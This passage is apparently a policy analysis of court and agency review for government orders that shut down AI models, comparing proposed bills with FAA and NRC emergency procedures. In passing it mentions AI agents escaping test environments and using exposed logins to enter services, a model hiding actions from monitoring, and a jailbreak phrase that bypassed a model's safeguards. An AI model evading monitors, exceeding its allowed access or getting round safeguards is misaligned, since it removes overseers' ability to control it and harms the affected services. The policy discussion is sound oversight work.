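A developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (technical records of how the system ran) so that they are available for any later review. The developer must also, as far as practicable, tell users about the order and its likely effect on them, and must confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's site.

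The Secretary would have to send Congress a report that identifies the developer, the actions ordered and the determination behind them, but the draft sets no deadline. DHS would have to keep nonpublic information from the developer out of freedom-of-information releases, so customers might learn little about the evidence.

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the Act, or $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order. A developer that defied an emergency order for 18 days, the length of the June order, could owe $360 million.

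### An appeal, day by day

Suppose the Secretary orders a developer to switch off a chatbot model at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 because the model concealed some of its actions from monitoring software. The developer asks for reconsideration at the last moment and goes to court as soon as it has an answer. The last two estimates below are based on how quickly the D.C. Circuit moved in Anthropic's case against the Defense Department.

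| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 9 am | The Secretary issues the order |
| 3 March, 9 am | Deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider |
| 8 March | Deadline for the Secretary's answer, with silence counting as refusal |
| 9 March | The developer petitions the D.C. Circuit and asks for a stay |
| 30 April | Last day on which it could have petitioned |
| 6 April | Ruling on the stay, if it takes 28 days |
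| Late September | Ruling on the order, if it takes 200 days |

The bill lets the developer petition the court about the original order without first asking the Secretary to reconsider it. But a developer that does ask should wait for the answer before petitioning. In *TeleSTAR v. FCC* (1989), the D.C. Circuit held that a petition is "incurably premature" if the same party is still waiting for the agency to reconsider. A developer that asked the Secretary to reconsider on 2 March and petitioned the court on 3 March would probably have to file again after the Secretary answered.

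Reconsideration would be most useful for correcting a simple mistake, such as a misread log file. It would help much less in a dispute about how dangerous the model was, because the developer would have two days to assemble its evidence and the same Secretary would decide.

If the Secretary does not answer, the court has no new reasons to examine. The draft also does not expressly require the Secretary to explain the original order to the developer in writing. An unexplained order would be vulnerable under the APA, but the developer might wait months for a ruling. Federal agencies normally have 40 days to give an appeals court the record of their decision, so the judges might have to rule on a stay before seeing it.

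### What the appeal clause leaves open

The draft does not specify how closely a court should examine an order, so the APA's standard would probably apply. In *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA* (2004), the Environmental Protection Agency had stopped a mining company from building a new generator. The Clean Air Act gave no standard for reviewing the agency's orders, so the Supreme Court applied the APA's "arbitrary and capricious" test. Under *Loper Bright*, the judges would also decide for themselves what counts as a loss-of-control scenario.

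Under the draft, a request for reconsideration does not stay the order, but the draft has no such rule for a petition to the court. The court would probably apply the normal rule that the developer must ask for a stay and satisfy the four-factor test in *Nken v. Holder*. A developer might argue from this omission that Congress meant a petition to suspend the order automatically, but that would be a strange result for an emergency power, because any developer could restart its model by filing one.

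#### Customers

Only a covered company subject to an order has a stated right to petition the D.C. Circuit. A customer like Legion LegalTech might try to sue under the APA instead. The government would cite *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), in which consumers challenged federal orders that raised the price of milk. The statute gave milk dealers a way to challenge the orders but did not mention consumers, and the Supreme Court inferred that Congress had meant to bar consumers from challenging them in court.

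A customer could reply that courts normally presume that Congress allows review, and that the developer might not protect its customers' interests. It is hard to predict how a court would rule, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill. If the developer petitions, a customer can ask to join its case.

People who want a model taken offline would have no right to demand an order. The Secretary "may" act after an incident but does not have to, so *Heckler v. Chaney* would probably prevent them from challenging a refusal.

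#### Orders without an end

An order under the bill has no expiry date, and the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the June order. A developer in that position would have missed the bill's 48-hour deadline for reconsideration by more than two weeks. It could still go to court, but the judges would normally consider whether the order was justified when the Secretary made it, not whether the new classifier had since fixed the problem.

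A developer that finished its repair in May, after the 60 days had run out, would be in a worse position. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order and try to challenge a refusal as a new decision, but the bill doesn't provide for such a request or set a deadline for answering it.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators handle emergencies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend or revoke a pilot's or airline's certificate if it believes safety requires it. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying during the appeal. The NTSB must decide the full appeal within 60 days.

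The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same three numbers but gives the developer much less protection. The official who issued the order also gives the five-day answer, and the 60 days are the developer's deadline for going to court, not a deadline for a decision.

Congress added the five-day check to aviation law in 2000, after pilots complained that the FAA declared emergencies too readily. The check is quick because an NTSB judge considers only whether suspending the order during the appeal would probably reduce safety, and leaves the remaining issues for later. A reviewer of an AI shutdown could likewise decide within days whether the model had to stay offline for now, without settling how dangerous it was.

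Grounding an entire type of aircraft is more like shutting down a model, because many businesses lose the use of a product at once. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and lifted the order in November 2020. The statute on court review of such orders lets anyone with a "substantial interest" petition for review within 60 days. It makes the FAA's factual findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them, and it lets the court stay the order for good cause. Congress could adopt the same rules for AI shutdowns.

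#### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

The recipient of an immediate order usually has 20 or 30 days to demand a hearing. It can also ask an administrative judge at the NRC to lift the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The agency's staff must respond within five days, and the judge must then rule quickly. The order stays in force in the meantime. The judge upholds its immediate effect if there is adequate evidence, meaning enough for a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges.

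Other people harmed by the order can also ask for a hearing, but people who want stricter measures usually cannot. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the attorney general of Massachusetts wanted to argue that the NRC should do more to correct poor management at the Pilgrim nuclear plant. The D.C. Circuit let the NRC refuse him a hearing because the agency had limited the proceeding to whether its order was justified. He could still petition the NRC for a new order.

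Both systems depend on judges and staff who already know the industry. No independent tribunal of this kind exists for AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which would help decide whether to issue a shutdown order under Lieu's bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day as Lieu's bill. Most of it concerns transparency and outside audits. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could therefore apply to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack and to a new model that has earned no money.

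The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or certain other crimes, or by escaping human control. The government could act before an incident happens, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it would have to wait for one.

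The word "imminent" may limit the government less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". If a model could help someone attack a hospital next year, Commerce could argue that the risk is already present. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless.

The definition would also affect a dispute like the one about Fable 5. It excludes risks from information already available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so Anthropic's evidence that rival models found the same software flaws would not satisfy the exclusion. Its evidence that the flaws were already publicly known would be more useful. Commerce would still have to connect the jailbreak to a possible incident of the required size, which neither Lutnick's letter nor Sacks's public account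 did.

#### Time limits and a hearing

Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Commerce would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless Commerce renewed it based on a new finding.

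A provisional order that Commerce issued on 1 March 2027 would end by 15 April. If Commerce issued a final order on 15 April, that order would end by 14 July. A model could therefore be offline for 135 days before Commerce had to justify a renewal, which is much longer than the June order lasted. But Commerce must state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed.

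The developer could request an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The summary does not include a deadline for the hearing or a right for customers to take part.

Many orders would expire before a court ruled on them, which would make more cases moot. But the 90-day limit on orders would also help developers use the mootness exception for disputes too short for full review.

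Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not use ECRA to avoid review when acting on such a risk. Officials could still try to use export controls for another reason, such as the risk of foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June.

### Other proposals

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, proposes a more gradual response in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Rasser recommends a new agency with its own funding and fixed terms for its leaders. In an emergency, the agency would review the evidence within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. An independent body would check the finding, and the agency would have to publish or record a written determination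 within 30 days.

Under Rasser's proposal, an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, if officials don't answer a developer's request, the request fails and the order continues. Rasser's rule gives officials a reason to finish on time, but it could let a dangerous model return because an understaffed agency was late. He would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he says has only about 30 staff.

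Rasser argues that 72 hours can be enough because the agency would already have tested the model before release and would only have to check a specific new claim. This is plausible if the claim is, for example, that "fix this code" gets past Fable 5's safeguards, but finding out whether the technique makes real attacks easier could take much longer.

He would match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability whose safeguards people could bypass would justify temporary restrictions. Anthropic and the government would probably have disagreed about which description fitted Fable 5, but a court could at least have compared the evidence with the remedy.

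| | Who can ask for early review? | Who decides, and when? | Does the order stay in force meanwhile? | When does the order end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA certificate order | The holder, within 48 hours | The NTSB, within 5 days | Yes | If the NTSB finds no emergency, it suspends the order during the appeal |
| NRC immediate order | The recipient | An NRC judge, with no fixed number of days | Yes | No general time limit |
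| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, within 48 hours | The Secretary of Homeland Security, within 5 days | Yes | No time limit |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | An expedited hearing, with no stated number of days | Not stated in the summary | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final |
| Rasser's proposal | Independent check is automatic | Written determination within 30 days | Yes, if the agency meets its deadlines | When the agency lifts it or misses a deadline |

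Congress could also impose a halt itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Courts would then have no official's decision to review, so a developer would have to argue that the law was unconstitutional or did not cover its model. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, so developers could dispute its scope.

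The law Amodei has proposed, like the FRONTIER Act, would allow officials to act before an incident, even by blocking training. A court could then have to review a prediction about a model that had not finished training.

### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Bills that have not passed by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

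The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January. If that fails, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, will help lead a new bipartisan AI safety caucus. The bill's critics include Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use it to stop cyber intrusions (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

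The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but its text may still change. Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws, including audit requirements, would stay in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, write that her 19 November outline also expands incident reporting. They mention no change to the emergency orders. Ten days after the outline, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

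Rasser's agency remains a proposal. The Sanders and Casar bill has gained support in the party, since Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has based his own plan on it. But a complete pause would be harder to pass than a power to stop one model in an emergency.

Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. If every Democrat voted to override, supporters would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

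## Should these decisions be open to outside review?

Outside review is easier to justify for a government order to shut down a model than for a developer's decision to pause, because the order imposes losses on other people, while a developer that pauses mostly gives up its own income. A developer's decision not to pause is more like a government order, because a mistake may harm people outside the company.

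Few critics of the June order denied that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wants the government to have that power. AI Village, which runs public tests of AI safeguards, also accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states may regulate their AI companies. Dilyn Loveless observes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that the two sides disagreed about how serious a flaw has to be and what process should follow.

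### Government orders: the case for review

Officials can make mistakes that an outsider could catch. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led dozens of security specialists who asked Lutnick to lift the order. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos thought the White House was alarmed because Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which is code showing that a software flaw is real. He said only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully automated attack.

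A reviewer could have tested that claim and asked why the order covered Mythos 5, since Amazon's jailbreak gave nothing new to the vetted partners who used that model. Commerce may have had a good answer, but nobody required it to give one.

The government's reply is that experts had already checked. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who said officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". An NSA check has some value, but it is unclear what the agency concluded. It might have confirmed that the jailbreak worked without deciding whether the jailbreak made real attacks easier. AI Village points out that no frontier model resists every jailbreak, so a working jailbreak can't by itself justify a shutdown.

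Review can also expose favouritism. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the law should treat similar cases alike. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient.

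*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an administration official explained the difference by claiming that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which weakens the charge that it was singling out Anthropic. But both companies dealt with officials in private, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had applied the same standard to each.

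Secret evidence makes error and favouritism harder to detect. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Use of the jailbreak by such a group would have been a much better reason to act quickly than a few known bugs. But if the suspicion was wrong, Anthropic might have been able to disprove it, because it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

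Finally, the people who depended on the models had no part in the talks. Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he writes that Firefox developers fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Mythos Preview found them. But by late May, he reports, only 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects had a patch. Many projects were short of people to make repairs, so losing Fable 5 for 19 days may have delayed fewer repairs than the number of discoveries suggests.

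Forrester's *Total Recall* blames customers' reliance on a single supplier, not government oversight, and recommends testing a fallback model in advance. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, offers similar advice. A fallback would reduce the loss for a company like Legion LegalTech, but it helps less if the customer chose a model for something other models can't do.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) proposes safeguards that would still let the government act. Officials would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, and the company could appeal that finding. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

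### Government orders: the case for restraint

The main argument against review is that it takes time. Loveless describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the cautious choice, because officials can stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, gives the more alarming example of OpenAI's agents, which roamed the internet for four days in July and used exposed logins to get into at least four services.

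This is a good reason not to require a hearing before every order, but it does not rule out a hearing afterwards. Even in June there was some time beforehand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source who said the government phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived more than four hours after the call, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who spoke of "begging them for hours". US judges can approve urgent search warrants by phone, so a judge could have examined the order that afternoon, though perhaps not very thoroughly.

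Some evidence is also too sensitive to publish. Criminals could learn to use a jailbreak from a full account of it, and intelligence about a foreign group might reveal a source. Judges can read such evidence in private. Since 1978, a US federal court has met mostly in secret to review requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. It usually hears only from the government and approves the great majority of requests, so a similar court for AI would need someone to argue the other side.

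Judges also know less about AI than specialists do. Moloney (2025), a legal comment on export blacklists, says experts at BIS are crucial to identifying dangerous foreign buyers, although it finds their listings opaque and slow. But knowing who is likely to misuse a product is different from knowing what a model can do. Kessler said that analyzing what models can do belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick, a former financier, had to rely on experts just as a judge would.

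A judge can appoint an independent expert, and can sometimes spot an error without one. Judge Lin did not need to understand how Claude works to see that nobody had rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter a deployed model.

Judges may also defer too much to officials. A lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI warns that AI crises will let presidents exploit the deference courts have shown them in emergencies since the Civil War. Review by a deferential judge could make a poor order look sound. An expiry date would still help, because it would end the order even if the judge believed everything officials said.

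### Critics of any shutdown power

Some critics don't want Congress to create any shutdown power. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the AI Kill Switch Act to science fiction scenarios, although the attack on Hugging Face happened before the article came out.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory off switch would create a weakness in the banks and power grids that come to rely on AI. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A year later, researchers found a flaw in the chip that others could exploit.

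The Clipper Chip is a poor comparison for a model on the developer's own servers, because it gave the government its own access, while the bill leaves the switch with the developer. Anthropic already had such a switch in June, when it turned off both models within hours. The risk would be greater if Congress required an off switch inside software that a power company runs itself.

The critics have a stronger point about foreign customers. After the June order, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. Rejecting the bill would not solve this problem, because Commerce has already claimed the power under ECRA to restrict a model. A French hospital would have more reason to trust a power with published limits and a right of appeal, but it might still prefer a French model.

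Another objection is that a power to block models could protect big companies from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this argument against Amodei's proposals. A right of appeal would help smaller rivals only if they could afford to use it.

### Developers' decisions to pause or continue

A developer that pauses for safety loses time while its competitors keep working. If it also had to justify the pause to a regulator, its managers might wait for stronger evidence before stopping. After an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models within days. If OpenAI's lawyers had expected to defend the decision at a hearing, they might have wanted a longer investigation first.

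A developer can still impose a restriction for bad or selfish reasons. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against using it to develop frontier language models, which is work its competitors do. It later made the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). No regulator had to order the change, but users could object only once they knew about the safeguards. Requiring developers to disclose restrictions may therefore be enough in most cases.

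The opposite worry is that outsiders can't make the company pause and don't have to agree before it resumes. A hospital with vulnerable software, for example, has no say in whether OpenAI restarts a training run. The executives who decide have spent heavily on the model and may see a rival catching up.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results, with protections against political favouritism. This would address reckless releases, but because the blocking power applies to deployment, it would not clearly have covered OpenAI's decision to restart training in August.

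### Should review be one-sided?

Under one-sided review, a developer could stop whenever it liked but would need outside agreement to start again. Only restarting is reviewed because other people may suffer most of the harm if the developer resumes too soon. A developer that pauses unnecessarily bears much of the loss itself, so it already has a reason to resume.

Drug trials work in a similar way. On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine after a participant became ill. It did not need permission to pause. British regulators let the UK trial resume six days later, but the US regulator did not let the US trial restart until 23 October.

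A slow review can turn a pause into a permanent closure. In 2012, the owner of the San Onofre nuclear plant in California found unexpected wear in its steam generators, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission barred the company from restarting the reactors without permission. In October, the company asked to restart one at reduced power. Eight months later it still had no decision, so it closed the plant for good. An AI developer that feared a similar delay might prefer not to pause its system.

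Basing the review on what the model did or can do, rather than on whether the company paused, would avoid this. For example, a law could require the developer to get an outside evaluator's agreement to continue training beyond 14 days after any escape from a test environment. OpenAI would then face the same review whether or not it paused, so it would have no extra reason to keep training. Altman and Brockman's proposal to require proof of safeguards at each capability threshold has the same advantage.

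Companies could still avoid review by hiding incidents or not looking for them. The Atlantic Council sees a similar danger in government orders, because developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. It argues that the thresholds for review should therefore not depend on what companies volunteer. For developers' own decisions, evaluators with METR's level of access would make incidents harder to hide.

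A government's decisions to stop a model need review at least as much as its decisions to let the model return. Officials don't lose revenue when they halt a model, but they may be blamed if they leave it running and someone uses it in an attack. That gives them a reason to be too cautious.

### When is an interim halt worth its cost?

Whoever decides, the model must be either on or off during a review. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. Leaving a dangerous model on causes a loss of *H* a day, and switching off a safe one causes a loss of *C* a day. The expected daily loss is therefore *pH* with the model on and (1 − *p*)*C* with it off. An interim halt is justified when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*H* + *C*).

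Suppose *H* is $90 million, *C* is $10 million and *p* is 20%. The expected cost per day is $18 million if the model stays on and $8 million if it is switched off, so the halt is justified. It would be justified whenever *p* is above 10%. All the figures here and in the tables are illustrative, not estimates for a real model.

| *H*, daily harm if dangerous | *C*, daily cost if safe | Halt if *p* is above |
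|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $90 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $990 million | $10 million | 1% |
| $90 million | $30 million | 25% |
| $90 million | $90 million | 50% |

Much of the June argument was about these quantities. The security specialists thought *C* was high, because defenders had lost a valuable tool. They also thought *H* was low, because attackers could do the same things with other models and only the additional harm counts. A tested fallback model reduces *C*, which makes a halt easier to justify.

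Judge Richard Posner (1986) used a formula of this kind for preliminary injunctions in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. His probability was the chance that the plaintiff would win the case, which differs from the chance that a model is dangerous, since an order against a dangerous model can still be unlawful. His court had already said in *Vogel v. American Society of Appraisers* that a modest chance of success is enough when the harms are very unequal. Posner admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on the formula's terms. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, another judge called the formula "intellectually diverting" but preferred the traditional test.

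The formula also shows why a fast review can be worth more than a thorough one. In the first example, *p* is 20% and the model is already off. Suppose a thorough review takes 200 days and is always right, while a quick check takes five days and is wrong 10% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe. If the quick check is wrong, the thorough review corrects the mistake on day 200.

| Expected cost | Thorough review only | Quick check first |
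|---|---|---|
| Safe model off, days 1 to 5 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Safe model off, days 6 to 200 | $1,560 million | $156 million |
| Dangerous model on, days 6 to 200 | $0 | $351 million |
| Total | $1,600 million | $547 million |

The quick check cuts the expected cost by about two-thirds, even though it sometimes lets a dangerous model return. But if *H* were $990 million, the expected cost with the quick check would rise to about $4.1 billion, and waiting for the thorough review would be better. The quick check would then be worth using only if it missed fewer than about 4% of dangerous models. The formula is least helpful for a model that might cause a single irreversible catastrophe, because a daily average describes that risk badly.

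### Where the sides really disagree

The formula adds up the losses regardless of who bears them. In Posner's case, the company that won the injunction had to post a $5 million bond in case it later lost. A government that shuts down a model posts no bond, so customers and the developer bear the loss even if the order was a mistake. Compensation would be fairer to them, but it might make officials hesitate in a real emergency. Britain pays farmers for healthy animals it slaughters to contain foot-and-mouth disease, which also gives farmers less reason to hide an outbreak. A similar scheme could make developers more willing to report a jailbreak.

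The sides also disagree about how much evidence the government should disclose. Krikorian wants a published threshold and written reasons. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can challenge secret evidence for someone who is not allowed to see it. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that the suspects must still be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. By that standard, officials would have had to tell Anthropic which technique worried them and what it had produced, but not how they came to suspect a Chinese group of using it.

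The hardest disagreement to resolve may be over who has the expertise to judge. Trump's June executive order told the NSA to decide, through classified tests, which models need special attention. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to lead because it works under public agreements with developers, but notes that CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director. Krikorian says the administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the June order, which would be a bad sign for CAISI's independence. Amodei would also accept private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, but they might depend on developers for access or income.

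Bullock (2026) argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate very advanced AI before they need it. Reviewers can check a decision quickly only if they already know the model and have the equipment to test it. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the developer and the government for the facts, and in June those two disagreed about what Amazon's researchers had found.
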